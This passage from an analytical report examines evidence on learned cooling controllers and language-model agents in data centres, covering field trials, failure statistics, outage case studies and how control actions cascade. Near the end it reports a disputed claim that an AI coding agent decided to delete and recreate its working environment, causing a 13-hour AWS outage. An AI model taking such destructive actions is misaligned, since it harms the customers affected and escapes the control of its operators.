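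Google reported that cooling efficiency had improved by 12% when direct AI control started and by about 30% nine months later. It measured efficiency in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kW of heat removed) and compared the results with the record from before AI control. Over roughly the same period, the training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. In Google's post, Gamble and Gao credit the extra data for the rise. That is plausible, but the published curve is not enough to separate the effect of the data from other possible causes, such as weather. The curve is a trailing twelve-month average that covers a single winter, and one operator singled out the controller's use of winter weather to make colder water. The post describes no parallel run of the old rules in the same weather.

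Google also limited the controller to a narrow range of settings at first, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range later. The good safety record of 2018 therefore comes from operation within that narrow range.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* leaves this system out of its confirmed cases for lack of a primary source. Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, come close to providing one when they call its algorithm "similar" to BCOOLER's, though the word could cover large differences. The system is a learned controller however alike the two algorithms are. Neither their account nor Gamble and Gao's is recent enough to show what Google runs in 2026.

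*Deploying Reinforcement Learning based Economizer Optimization at Scale* (Cui, Yap and colleagues, 2023) describes a learned policy that Amazon uses for rooftop cooling units on ordinary buildings, not data centres. An economizer is a damper that lets in outdoor air when it is cool and dry enough to reduce the compressor's work. Every hour, the policy recommends the limits beyond which the damper should close to its minimum, for more than 10,000 units at over 200 sites. Staff see the recommendations on a web page and enter them by hand.

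Amazon did not let the software change the setpoints automatically, partly because that permission would also give it access to more critical setpoints, which could disable a unit completely. The operators also did not yet trust the algorithm. Cui and colleagues calculated the published saving, 5% of average power, from one month of past records for one unit, using the standard ASHRAE settings as the baseline. Amazon withheld the live results. Cui and colleagues estimate a saving of more than $250,000 a year, or about $25 per unit, and expect the full benefit only once the settings are applied automatically.

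Meta went straight to direct control of its one setpoint, the supply airflow. For the region where the pilot began in 2021, Meta reports 20% less fan energy and 4% less water, averaged over various weather conditions. The baseline is the airflow the building management system would have chosen from a few inputs, such as server load and cold-aisle temperature. Because fan power scales with the cube of airflow, a 20% saving needs only about 7% less air. This is mildly reassuring, since on average the halls stayed close to conditions their operators already knew.

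By 2024 Meta was extending the method to its existing data centres and planned to use it in new ones designed for AI. The pilot halls use outdoor air, but most of Meta's newest AI data centres pump a mixture of water and glycol around a sealed loop, according to its *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026). Experience with controlling airflow is weak evidence about controlling these loops, which leave much less time to correct a mistake.

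### Trials against a working baseline

The two BCOOLER trials are the best designed of those covered here, although they took place in commercial buildings. For three months at each site, BCOOLER and the conventional sequence of operations controlled the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. They also excluded the first two hours after each handover, so that the lingering effects of one controller would not affect the other's results. BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the conventional sequence at one site and 13% less at the other. The conventional sequence had been tuned beforehand as part of the project, so an average plant might have saved more.

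BCOOLER saved the most energy in cool weather and at low load. On hot days near full capacity it had fewer options, so its advantage over the rule-based controller shrank but did not disappear. A plant near full capacity also has the least spare capacity to make up for a bad decision. Both trials ran between seasons, one from mid-July to the start of November, so the hours that matter most for safety were probably a small part of the data.

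BCOOLER met the limits on sensor readings most of the time, about as often as the conventional rules did. Some limits turned out to be too tight, and both controllers broke them until the team and Trane revised them, so a breach in the data may reflect a badly chosen limit. The team also fixed software during the trial, so the results describe a controller with engineers available to fix it. The energy results exclude the two hours after each handover, which was right for measuring energy but leaves out a time when problems are likely.

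Zhan and colleagues have the strongest published evidence from inside a data centre. In 2024 their policy ran in a closed loop in two rooms of a commercial site in China. The operator first let it control 4 of the 11 air-cooling units in a room, then 6, then all 11. Over 2,000 hours, in runs of a few hours to two weeks, the team observed no breach of the temperature or operating limits. The policy used 14 to 21% less energy than the default PID loops.

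The longest comparison is the most convincing. The policy ran four units for two weeks in June, and the PID loops then ran the same four for two weeks in July. The policy used less energy at every level of server load, and both kept the cold aisles below 25 °C. The headline figures of 20 and 21% are less convincing because they compare runs of 55 and 24 hours in late October and November, with every unit under learned control, with a few hours of PID control in early May.

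Those percentages also leave out the chillers, because the team divided the energy of the air-cooling units by the energy of the servers. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the chilled-water valves slightly, which moved some of the work to equipment outside the calculation. The team expects that effect to be marginal. In these rooms the units used only 4 to 6% as much energy as the servers, so even the best result saves about 1% of server energy.

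The team also tried rival methods on the 22-server testbed, where a mistake would do little damage, for six hours at each of three loads. Two other learned controllers used less energy in some tests but let the cold aisle exceed its 22 °C threshold. A different learned controller might therefore not have matched the clean record in the commercial rooms.

For liquid-cooled AI racks, the main public results are company figures. Phaidra says it tested its controller against well-tuned PID loops in live production, on an NVIDIA cluster that was training language models and on CoreWeave's racks. It reports that coolant temperature overshot by 75 to 80% less when the load jumped. The announcement does not include the test length, number of load jumps or peak temperature. An 80% cut could mean that the overshoot fell from 5 °C to 1 °C, which would be important, or from 0.5 °C to 0.1 °C, which would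 not.

Phaidra and CoreWeave are now extending the controller throughout CoreWeave's liquid-cooled fleet. Phaidra also wants operators to use the steadier temperatures to run warmer supply water, so that the chillers do less work. This would use up some of the safety margin gained from better control. If the learned controller then failed, the fallback controller would take over a warmer loop and have less time to prevent overheating.

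### Why the savings cannot be ranked

It is tempting to put these results in order, with Google's 30% at the top. The table shows why that would be a mistake.

| Source | Autonomy | What the figure measures | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and Gao | Supervised control | Electricity per ton of cooling | Performance before AI control | 12%, later about 30% |
| Luo and colleagues | Closed loop through the building management system | Energy of the chiller plant | Tuned rules on alternate days | 9% and 13% |
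| Meta | Direct control of one setpoint | Energy of the supply fans | Previous airflow rule | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Closed loop | Air-unit energy relative to server energy | Default PID loops | 14–21% |
| Cui and colleagues | Advice | Calculated power of one rooftop unit | Standard ASHRAE settings | 5% |
| Phaidra | Closed loop | Temperature overshoot | Tuned PID loops | 75–80% |

The percentage saving reported for a learned controller depends on the baseline and on which equipment is counted. Suppose a plant draws 100 kW under neglected control rules, 85 kW after an engineer tunes them, and 77 kW under a learned controller. The learned controller saves 23% against the neglected rules and 9% against the tuned ones. If fans use a third of the cooling energy, a 20% cut in fan energy reduces cooling energy by about 7%, and the whole building's energy by less.

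Reported savings are even harder to compare across the wider literature. Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier review in which they range from 2 to 89% for machine learning and from 5 to 90% for simple rules of thumb. Ranges that wide cannot show what a method would save at any one facility. The reinforcement-learning studies of cooling in Ullah and colleagues' sample report savings of 7 to 27%, but they also use different baselines. Ranking the controllers would require a trial that runs them in turn on one plant, as Luo and colleagues did with two controllers.

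### Operators' trust and language-model agents

Companies sell software that controls cooling directly, but it is hard to tell how many sites use it. The Uptime Institute (2025), which inspects and rates data centres, names Vigilent, Phaidra and Etalytics as examples of software that sets cooling setpoints automatically. In its survey of suppliers, *The Vendor Perspective* (2026), 37% offered some AI feature, and cooling optimisation was one of the two leading uses. An "AI feature" can be just a forecast on a screen, so this figure doesn't measure how many suppliers offer learned controllers.

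Operators are warier than suppliers. IEEE Spectrum reports that, in an Uptime survey of more than 600 operators, one in three would trust AI to control equipment and only 14% would trust it to change equipment configurations. A year later, the Uptime Institute (2026) found that expectations had fallen slightly and that operators still preferred AI for analysing sensor data and predicting maintenance. The share who expected AI to reduce human error fell by 11 percentage points to 40%, according to Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026).

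Suppliers have also started to sell language-model agents for these control rooms. In these programs, a language model works through a task by reading data and calling other software. The learned controllers described so far can change only a fixed list of settings, but an agent might read manuals, look up alarms and issue many kinds of command, so its risk depends heavily on the permissions people give it.

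Some of these tools are read-only and cannot change a setpoint. Salivio (2026), in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations*, reports that the data-centre company Aligned is deploying one of them, Phaidra's Prism, across its sites. Prism reads building data, power data and operating documents, looks for early signs of faults and answers operators' questions in ordinary language. A wrong answer can still do harm if an operator acts on it, but the operator has a chance to catch the error first.

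Other systems can take action themselves. Honeywell's Forge Cognition combines agents with digital twins, which are simulations updated from a facility's sensors, and can coordinate actions autonomously across existing systems. *AI platform for facility operations* (Climate Control News, 2026) reports that a pilot is under way at an NVIDIA campus. *Willow live in 47 countries* (Climate Control News, 2026) reports that Willow, another supplier, offers "supervised, autonomous action" in places that include data halls. *Noda Launches Agentic AI for Commercial Building Operations* (Russo, 2026) describes a product that, by the company's account, finds and fixes faults in commercial buildings without human intervention. Noda's chief executive said the technology had been only about 32% accurate a year earlier.

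These are suppliers' descriptions, and it is unclear from the word "agent" how much a language model decides. "Action" is also vague, since it could mean filing a repair order or changing a chiller's setpoint, and only a setpoint change can start a cascade within minutes. A buyer would need a list of the commands the software can send.

A system can also take drastic action without being opaque. NVIDIA (2026) describes software that responds to coolant leaks by stopping computing jobs, isolating servers and coordinating with the building management system, which controls the power circuits and cooling valves. These actions are more drastic than anything BCOOLER could do, but they follow policies that people configure in advance, based on where the leak is and how many devices it affects. An engineer can therefore read the policies to see why a rack lost power.

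### How much a clean record can prove

None of the trials was long enough to say much about rare failures. If failures arrive independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is

$$P(\text{no failures}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

The chance of seeing no failures in $T$ hours falls to 5% when $\lambda T$ is about 3, where $\lambda$ is the hourly failure rate. A run of $T$ hours without failures therefore excludes, with 95% confidence, only rates above $3/T$, a result known as the rule of three. For the 2,000 hours that Zhan and colleagues report, the limit is $3/2{,}000$ per hour, or about one failure every four weeks.

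The 2,000-hour trial could barely have ruled out a controller that overheated a room every four weeks, a failure rate no data centre would accept. A controller that failed once a year would have had an 80% chance of completing the trial without a failure. Ruling out more than one failure a year takes about three years of running without a failure. Ruling out more than one a decade takes 30 years, or a year in each of 30 halls.

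Even one failure per 670 hours is generous to the controller, because the total includes many hours when it ran only four units and PID loops ran the rest, so neighbouring units could have made up for its mistakes. The two whole-room runs that produced the highest savings total 79 hours, which alone rule out only rates above one failure per 26 hours.

The assumption of a constant failure rate is also doubtful, because failures tend to come with heatwaves, broken sensors and power cuts. Thousands of hours without such events are weak evidence of how a controller will behave in its first emergency. BCOOLER's networks were also retrained every day, so each version had at most a day's record. Combining those records assumes that retraining never makes the controller worse.

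The trials also don't show that learned control fails more often than the control it replaced. In the two-week comparison, neither the learned controller nor the PID loops had a recorded failure. If both fail very rarely, detecting a difference between them would take far more running time than either has had in these trials.

Large operators could estimate failure rates more precisely by adding up hours across many halls. Meta writes that temperatures in its pilot never went out of range but does not state how many hours that covers. Three years without a failure would rule out rates above about one a year. Gamble and Gao do not report total hours or the number of failures. Adding up hours works only if the halls are alike and fail independently, and halls that share one controller may not, because a faulty update could reach all of them on the same day.

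## Cooling and power failures in which automatic control played a part

Trials of learned controllers have been too short to reveal rare failures. Ordinary data centres have run for much longer, and detailed public accounts of some of their outages are the best available evidence of how cooling and power automation fails. These accounts mostly concern conventional controllers and protective devices. They show how automation can turn a small fault into a large one, but not how often a learned controller would do so.

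### AWS Tokyo, August 2019

On 23 August 2019, part of a Tokyo data centre belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, overheated. Amazon Web Services (2019) was unusually frank about the failure of its own safeguards in its *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon EBS Service Event*.

The site's control system ran on several host computers so that it could keep running if one failed. It used an outside supplier's code to exchange data with fans, chillers and temperature sensors, either directly or through programmable logic controllers. Just before the overheating, the system was switching away from one of its hosts. To give the new host current information about the site, it began exchanging data with other control systems and with cooling equipment throughout the building. A bug in the supplier's code made these exchanges excessive, and the control system stopped responding.

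AWS had planned for cooling equipment to run at maximum if the control system failed, until the system recovered. This worked in most of the building, but in a small part the equipment shut down instead. Operators tried their other safeguard, a "purge" mode that bypasses the control system and quickly blows hot air out of the building, but that failed too. They could see very little of what the cooling equipment was doing, because that information came through the control system. They had to check and reset the affected machines one by one, and found that the logic controllers for some air handlers had also stopped responding. Once they had reset these, the area began to cool.

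| Time in Tokyo | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 12:36 | Control system stops responding; some cooling shuts down; purge fails |
| 12:36 | Overheated servers start to switch off |
| 13:21 | Some requests for new virtual servers start to fail across the Tokyo region |
| 14:51 | Engineers fix the region-wide problem |
| 15:21 | Cooling returns |
| 16:05 | Customers can again start virtual servers in the affected zone |
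| 18:30 | Most customers' servers and storage work again |

AWS blames the failed logic controllers for both the missing maximum cooling and the failed purge. Both safeguards depended on these controllers, although they appeared independent. AWS then disabled the kind of switch between hosts that had triggered the bug and trained staff to recognise and reset the fault. It also began changing the air handlers so that purge mode would bypass the logic controllers, as it already did in the newest AWS designs.

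AWS was still investigating with its suppliers when it published the summary, and did not explain why the logic controllers failed in only one area. It also gave no time for the control failure, so outsiders cannot work out how long the hall took to overheat. The first public messages were even less precise. *AWS Network connectivity issues within ap-northeast-1*, a notice from the software company Elastic to its customers, reproduces an AWS update from the same day that describes the restored equipment as chillers and does not mention the air handlers' logic controllers.

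AWS writes that the control system was used to "control and optimize" cooling but does not mention machine learning, and the fault looks like an ordinary programming error. Replacing the rules with a model would not have removed it. A supervisory controller such as BCOOLER receives sensor readings and sends settings through the building management system, so it could have done neither when the hall most needed cooling.

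### AWS Frankfurt, June 2021

Two years after the Tokyo failure, in which operators could reach the equipment but could not see its condition from the control room, operators in Frankfurt could not get into the hall. DCD's *AWS Frankfurt shuts down when safety systems evacuate staff, block access* reports that a system failure disabled the air handlers in one AWS zone, and customers began to lose connections at 22:18 local time. Servers and network switches turned themselves off as they reached unsafe temperatures. After several redundant switches had shut down, many more virtual servers lost their connections.

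AWS said its staff would normally have restored the cooling before customers noticed. But a fire-suppression system released a chemical that removes oxygen from the air. The system is meant to react only to smoke, and there was no fire. Staff had to leave, and the hall stayed sealed until the fire brigade had inspected it and the air was breathable again. That kept engineers out for about an hour of the three-hour outage. AWS then switched the suppression system off and relied on other fire protection while it investigated what had triggered the discharge.

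A plan that relies on people resetting equipment by hand therefore works only if they can enter the room. DCD lists similar false discharges at a Microsoft Azure site in 2017 and at two other data centres in 2018. In *Annual outage analysis 2026*, a report for the Uptime Institute, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) found that the share of data-centre outages that operators blamed on fire suppression had risen by six percentage points in a year. They suggest wider use of these systems and accidental activation as possible reasons.

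### Virginia, July 2024: many data centres leave the grid together

A power disturbance can become a cooling problem because chillers are slow to restart. On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load in Virginia disconnected from the public grid almost simultaneously after six voltage dips, each lasting less than a tenth of a second.

The *Incident Review* from NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reports that a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV transmission line at about 7 p.m., causing a permanent short circuit. Automatic switches at each end disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it, which is useful when a fault is brief. Because this fault was still present, every attempt caused another voltage dip. The later dips came about 0.5, 16, 21, 76 and 82 seconds after the first. In all six, the voltage in the area fell to between 25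 and 40% of normal, and the grid's protection cleared the fault correctly.

Data centres have uninterruptible power supplies to handle voltage dips. In the common battery type, the batteries carry the load during a dip, and the supply returns it to the grid once the voltage recovers. But many sites also had a control scheme that counted dips and, typically after three within a minute, switched the site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a set of NERC slides, calls this "3 strikes you're out". When the third dip came, about 1,260 MW of load dropped off the grid and stayed off for hours.

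NERC attributes most of the lost load to the interaction between the line's reconnection sequence and these counters, and describes no malfunction in either. Repeated reconnection attempts make sense for a power line, and a site has good reason to stop relying on the grid after repeated dips. Testing the two schemes separately would not have revealed the problem, because it arose from their combined timing.

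The effect on the grid was small. Its frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle, while the voltage peaked at 7% above normal and operators switched off equipment to lower it. NERC does not report any overheating at the data centres. Such transfers can still put the sites at risk, because cooling equipment is sensitive to voltage disturbances and, as Donnellan and colleagues note, switching to generators sometimes fails.

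A larger event followed on the morning of 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which runs the regional grid, about 3,800 MW of data-centre load disconnected, the largest such loss in its history. A mechanical failure took a line out of service, and 2,970 MW of load transferred to backup power. Losing so much demand raised the grid voltage, and other data centres responded by disconnecting another 1,099 MW. (The two figures add up to more than the total, which PJM does not explain.) Some data centres were therefore reacting to the protective action of others, whereas in 2024 they had reacted to a faulty line.

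PJM rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes. Its committee chair, Emanuel Bernabeu, said that the data centres were too sensitive and had disconnected too early. According to Power Magazine, a data centre's own event log does not show the grid's difficulties in such an event as a problem. If the servers keep running, the event looks from the site like a successful transfer to backup power, and only someone comparing records from many sites and the grid would see the cascade.

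### Two recent overheating events

Trading on CME Group's markets stopped for more than ten hours in November 2025 because the data centre that hosts them, in Aurora, Illinois, overheated. The centre's owner, CyrusOne, attributed the failure to human error, saying that staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining cooling towers before freezing weather (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). Carrier Management (2025), citing a confidential report that Bloomberg had seen, adds that workers had switched the towers to a cold-weather mode the day before, that the cooling system could not cope when temperatures rose, and that the first attempts to fix it made matters worse.

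Too little automation may have been part of the problem. The site was about twenty years old and did not automate critical functions, and industry executives told Bloomberg that better controls can override human lapses. That is a fair general point, but without the full report it is hard to know whether any particular control would have caught this mistake. A learned controller could also make the same mistake. BCOOLER, for example, chooses settings for cold-weather operation, and a mode that is efficient on a freezing day can leave the plant short of cooling if the weather or the load changes.

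Even less is known about the overheating at an AWS data centre in Northern Virginia in May 2026. IsDown's *Increased Error Rate and Latency* (2026) preserves the messages that AWS sent to customers. Servers began to lose power at 16:20 Pacific time on 7 May, and AWS had restored power to some equipment by 21:12. It then brought back cooling and racks in stages, which it described as the safe way to proceed. According to SingleStore's *AWS Outage May 2026* (2026), cooling returned to its earlier level at 13:50 the next day, about 21.5 hours after the first servers lost power.

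In its messages, AWS calls this a "thermal event", which describes the symptom but not the cause. The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia, knocking Coinbase offline* notes that Amazon had not said why the cooling fell behind, or whether equipment or outdoor conditions were to blame. SingleStore, a database company, says the cause was neither a software bug nor a misconfiguration, but AWS's messages neither support nor contradict this. A control fault, a broken pump or a shortage of cooling capacity would each fit the public facts.

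### DynamoDB, October 2025

Automation can also undo the result it is meant to maintain. The clearest recent case comes from cloud software and involved no cooling fault. Many services depend on DynamoDB, an AWS database. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of working machines. AWS updates these directory entries automatically. According to Offbeat Engineer's engineering blog post *Half the Internet Broken for 14 Hours*, a planner monitors the state of the machines and writes plans for the addresses, and three separate "enactors", each in a different zone, apply them.

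On the night of 19 October 2025, a race condition left DynamoDB's domain name in Northern Virginia with no addresses. A race condition is a fault that appears only when processes happen to run in a certain order, so it can go unnoticed for years. According to BTW Media's *The region customers can leave but not always escape*, having three enactors did not help because they ran independently but all followed the same sequence of plans. BRG's *When Cyber Meets Concrete* reports that the system could not repair the empty entry itself, so someone had to correct it by hand.

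Secondary effects continued for nearly twelve hours after AWS repaired the original fault. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) dates the database errors from 23:48 Pacific time to 2:40 the next morning. Some load balancers, which spread traffic between servers, had connection errors from 5:30 until 14:09, and the disruption ended at 14:20.

A cooling plant with duplicate controllers could fail similarly. Running the same learned model on two computers protects against one of them breaking, but if the model outputs a bad setpoint, both computers will output it. Tokyo's control system also had several hosts, and the failure began during the switch between them.

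### How often data centres fail

Outages are becoming less common. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, report that 47% of operators had an outage with a noticeable impact in the previous three years, down from 50% in 2025 and 74% in 2020. Of the operators that had an outage, 10% rated their worst one serious or severe. Some of the decline is due to newer and larger sites making up more of the sample each year.

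Of 77 operators who estimated the cost of a significant or worse outage, 71% put it at $100,000 or more, and 19% put it at more than $1 million.

Power is the most common cause of impactful data-centre outages. It accounted for 45% of operators' most recent ones in Uptime's 2025 survey, down from 54% a year earlier. The drop may only reflect sampling error, because just 96 operators answered the question in 2025, giving a margin of error of about ten percentage points. A separate Uptime survey in early 2026 asked about failures of computing services more broadly, including those that begin outside the building. In that survey, 23% of respondents named networks as the most common cause, 21% named power and 8% named cooling.

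We cannot tell from these figures how often automatic control plays a part. Donnellan and colleagues list "controls failure" among the causes of power outages, but their overall list of causes has no category for cooling controls, so an operator could reasonably report an event like Tokyo's under either cooling or software. In the early 2026 survey, 92% of respondents said human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages, and Uptime treats it as a contributing factor rather than a root cause. Programming errors, bad settings and poor maintenance can all result from human error, so a high figure for human error does not imply a low one for automation.

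### The public record on learned controllers

None of the incidents described here, and none of the ten major outages of 2025 that Donnellan and colleagues list, has been publicly attributed to a learned cooling controller. Only one of those ten, CME's, was a cooling failure. These are well-known cases and far from a complete record, so they do not rule out such an incident.

A lack of reports would be weak evidence of safety even after a thorough search, partly because few reports would be expected. A rough calculation with Uptime's figures shows this. If 47% of operators have at least one impactful outage in three years, and outages arrive at a constant rate $r$, then

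$$1 - e^{-3r} = 0.47 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 0.21 \text{ per year}$$

Suppose that 8% of these outages start with cooling, a figure borrowed from computing services, and that 100 operators use learned controllers, an invented number. If learned controllers were as reliable as conventional ones, the group would have about 1.7 cooling outages a year. If one in ten were serious or severe, there would be one such outage every six years. If learned controllers doubled the rate, there would be one every three years. A few years without news of a serious or severe outage would not be enough to tell these rates apart, and many of the outages would have causes unrelated to the controller, such as a burst pipe.

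Outages may never become public. Uptime rates the accuracy of public reports as "poor". It found 122 publicly reported outages in 2025, mostly large failures of services that many people use, and for some of them nobody disclosed a cause. Its detailed incident database is much more accurate, but members share their reports under non-disclosure agreements. Most of the incidents in it did not lead to an outage, and problems with a learned controller may first appear in near misses like these. If an operator sees odd behaviour, switches to the fallback controller and loses no servers, outsiders have no reason to hear about it.

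Even large companies explain only some of their failures. AWS promises a public summary when an event has a broad and significant effect on customers and meets certain technical conditions, such as the loss of a large share of a service's infrastructure. In July 2026, its list had 18 entries going back to 2011. The list included the Tokyo failure but not the Frankfurt failure or the May 2026 overheating, although both of those shut down servers. If a learned controller overheated one hall for an hour, the event might well not meet AWS's conditions.

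Operators also have commercial reasons to withhold information. Donnellan and colleagues write that the few organisations with experience of AI built for data centres are reluctant to share their results, for fear of giving away a competitive advantage, so the public record contains few successes or failures. In the same survey, 31% of operators would let AI choose settings such as cooling setpoints within fixed ranges. This figure measures what operators would allow, so it doesn't show how many sites are running a learned controller that could fail.

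When an incident does become public, the parties may disagree about the cause. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* describes a dispute over a 13-hour interruption to one AWS service in mainland China in December 2025. Sources told the Financial Times that an AI coding agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed an employee's misconfigured access controls. Both accounts could be true, since an agent can delete only what its permissions allow. The same ambiguity would arise if a learned controller sent a poor setpoint and a chiller then tripped. The operator might record a chiller failure, or a mistake by whoever set the controller's limits, and leave the setpoint out of the report.

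The lack of public reports is some evidence that learned controllers do not often cause highly visible disasters. Google and Meta have run them for years, and customers or journalists would probably have noticed if they had repeatedly shut down large sites. But the lack of reports does not show whether learned controllers fail somewhat more or less often than the systems they replace.

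## How one control action sets off others

In several of these outages, most of the equipment worked as designed, and the damage grew because of how the machines affected one another. Cooling machines share air, water, sensors and electricity, so when one acts, the others measure a change and respond. These responses are usually harmless or useful, but they start a cascade when they add up to more than the original disturbance or remove capacity that the rest of the plant needs.

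### Too many units correcting one error

Suppose that $N$ identical cooling units read the same temperature sensor and act at the same moment. The error $e_t$ is the number of degrees above the setpoint at step $t$, and each unit changes its output by enough to remove a fraction $g$ of it. Together they remove $gN$ times the error, so

$$e_{t+1} = (1 - gN)\,e_t$$

The error shrinks only if $1-gN$ lies between −1 and 1, so $gN$ must be below 2. With $g = 0.3$, a single unit removes 30% of the error and never overshoots. Six units together remove 180%, so a room that is 1 °C too warm becomes 0.8 °C too cold, then 0.64 °C too warm, and gradually settles. Seven units remove 210%, and each swing is 10% larger than the last. Testing the seventh unit alone would not reveal this instability.

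Delay makes this much worse. If the units act on a reading that is one step old, perhaps because cold air takes time to reach the sensor, the equation becomes

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - gN\,e_{t-1}$$

Substituting $e_t = z^t$ gives $z^2 - z + gN = 0$. For $gN$ above ¼, both roots are complex numbers of size $\sqrt{gN}$, so the swings die away only if $gN$ is below 1. They die away with three units but not with four, because the four units keep correcting an error they have already removed.

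| Step | Six units, fresh reading | Seven units, fresh reading | Three units, old reading | Four units, old reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.80 | −1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.21 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| 3 | −0.51 | −1.33 | −0.80 | −1.40 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 1.46 | −0.89 | −1.16 |
| 5 | −0.33 | −1.61 | −0.17 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 1.77 | 0.63 | 1.91 |

For a reading that is $d$ steps old, the limit is $gN < 2\cos\!\big(\tfrac{d\pi}{2d+1}\big)$. At three steps the limit falls to about 0.45, so with $g = 0.3$ only a single unit is stable. A controller acting every 30 seconds would face a three-step delay if the plant took 90 seconds to respond. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses a 90-second delay between a change in computing load and the cooling response, but this value comes from earlier literature, not from a fit to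 metered cooling power.

Smoothing, like delay, lowers the limit on $gN$. In the simple model, averaging the last five corrections lowers it from 2 to about 0.95, slightly below the limit of 1 for a full step of delay. Zhan and colleagues average their policy's outputs in this way.

The outcome depends on timing as well as the number of units. If seven units act one after another, each on a fresh reading, each removes 30% of the remaining error, and 8% of the original error is left after one round. Engineers can also divide $g$ by the number of units, but they then have to adjust $g$ whenever a unit starts or stops.

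The model leaves out much of how a real plant behaves. Real fans and valves have maximum and minimum settings, so growing swings level off into a steady cycle. Each unit mainly affects nearby sensors, and units rarely act in perfect unison. Air, metal and water store heat, which smooths fast swings but delays the response. The integral term in a PID loop adds further lag. The limit of seven is therefore not meaningful for any real hall, but adding units, raising gains and slowing readings still push a real plant towards oscillation.

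Some field evidence comes from Zhan and colleagues, who attribute part of their energy saving to less oscillation and overshoot than under the separate PID loops. Fan speeds and valve openings briefly changed drastically during one two-day period under PID control, but not during the two days shown for the learned policy. They did not trace the cause, so the episode is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it. The clearest case of many devices reacting to one signal is electrical. The counters that disconnected data centres across Virginia in 2024 all responded to the same voltage dips.

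### Loops that undo each other's work

Two control loops can also push in opposite directions, as when one cooling unit dries the air while the next humidifies it. *Humidity Control in Data Centers* (Sorell and Herrlin, 2017) compares this to controlling a car's speed with the brake and the accelerator at once.

Two cooling units can work against each other even when both humidity sensors are accurate. Relative humidity is the moisture in the air as a share of what air at that temperature could hold, and warmer air can hold more. Air at 27 °C and 50% relative humidity contains almost twice as much moisture as air at 16 °C and 50%. Units in warmer and cooler parts of a room will therefore get different readings from equally moist air. One can then add moisture while the other removes it, so each makes the other work harder.

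Humidifying and dehumidifying a room at the same time is usually just wasteful, but a humidifier that boils water also adds heat that the cooling must remove. Sorell and Herrlin warn that control is more likely to become unstable if a plant's humidifying and dehumidifying ranges overlap. They recommend measuring dew point, which is nearly uniform across a well-designed room, and keeping a wide band in which neither process runs. ENERGY STAR's *Make Humidification Adjustments* suggests leaving humidity control to two units placed far apart, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory suggests coordinating the controls centrally or using a single unit.

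### One sensor feeding many decisions

If a shared sensor reads 1 °C too low, every unit that relies on it will let the room run 1 °C too warm, and none of the loops will register an error. If each unit has its own sensor, a bad reading directly affects only that unit, and its neighbours partly compensate.

Luo and colleagues found drifting sensors in the chiller plants that BCOOLER controlled. When only one chiller is running, all the water in the common supply pipe comes from that chiller, so the sensors in the two places should agree. They sometimes disagreed, and the gap changed abruptly when someone recalibrated the chiller sensors.

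BCOOLER had learned to correct for some sensor miscalibration, but once someone repairs the sensor, that correction introduces an error. The networks retrained every day on all the data collected, so readings from before a repair could outnumber later ones for some time. A fixed rule would be wrong until the repair, but would not need to retrain afterwards. Luo and colleagues do not report that an outdated correction caused a bad decision.

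### Trips that overload the remaining machines

If $n$ machines share a load equally and one trips, the load on each of the others rises by a factor of $n/(n-1)$. If one of five chillers running at 85% of capacity tripped, the other four would be loaded to 106%. If the overload tripped another, the remaining three would be at 142%, and so on until none was left or someone reduced the heat load. Five chillers can absorb the loss of one only if they run at 80% or less, or if a spare starts in time.

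Saving energy can reduce this reserve. Luo and colleagues found that, in mild weather, one chiller used less energy than two at a load of about 200 tons (700 kW of heat), but more at 800 tons. Running a single chiller at the lower load therefore saves energy, but a trip would then remove all the mechanical cooling. Conventional control sequences create the same risk, since they start the second chiller only when the first is heavily loaded.

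### A change of controller

Handing the plant from one controller to another can change many settings at once. Suppose a learned controller has been supplying water at 9 °C with slow pumps, and the fallback controller's rules specify 7 °C and fast pumps. When the fallback controller takes over, it orders both changes immediately, and the chillers respond as if the load had jumped.

Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after each daily handover, which suggests they expected the effects to last up to that long, but they did not publish how large the effects were. Zhan and colleagues' evidence is more reassuring. When their policy took over all the air-cooling units in two rooms, the temperature of the water supplied to the units and the speed of the chilled-water pumps stayed about the same. However, they chose periods of steady server load, and a handover during a fault would be harder.

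BCOOLER hands over control when no combination of settings passes its checks. Luo and colleagues report that the limits on its actions sometimes together ruled out every action. When those limits are set correctly, BCOOLER is most likely to have no permitted settings when readings are already close to their limits, so the handover would tend to come when the plant is least able to absorb a sudden change.

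### Failures that outlast their trigger

Some cascades continue after the original problem has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced a framework for such failures in large computer services, and *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) set out the framework's three states. A *stable* system recovers by itself from a temporary overload. A *vulnerable* system copes with its normal load, but a large enough trigger can push it into a *metastable failure*, an overload sustained by a feedback loop.

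Their example is a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache that handles 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle, and its replies time out. The cache refills only from those replies, so it stays empty, and restarting it does not help.

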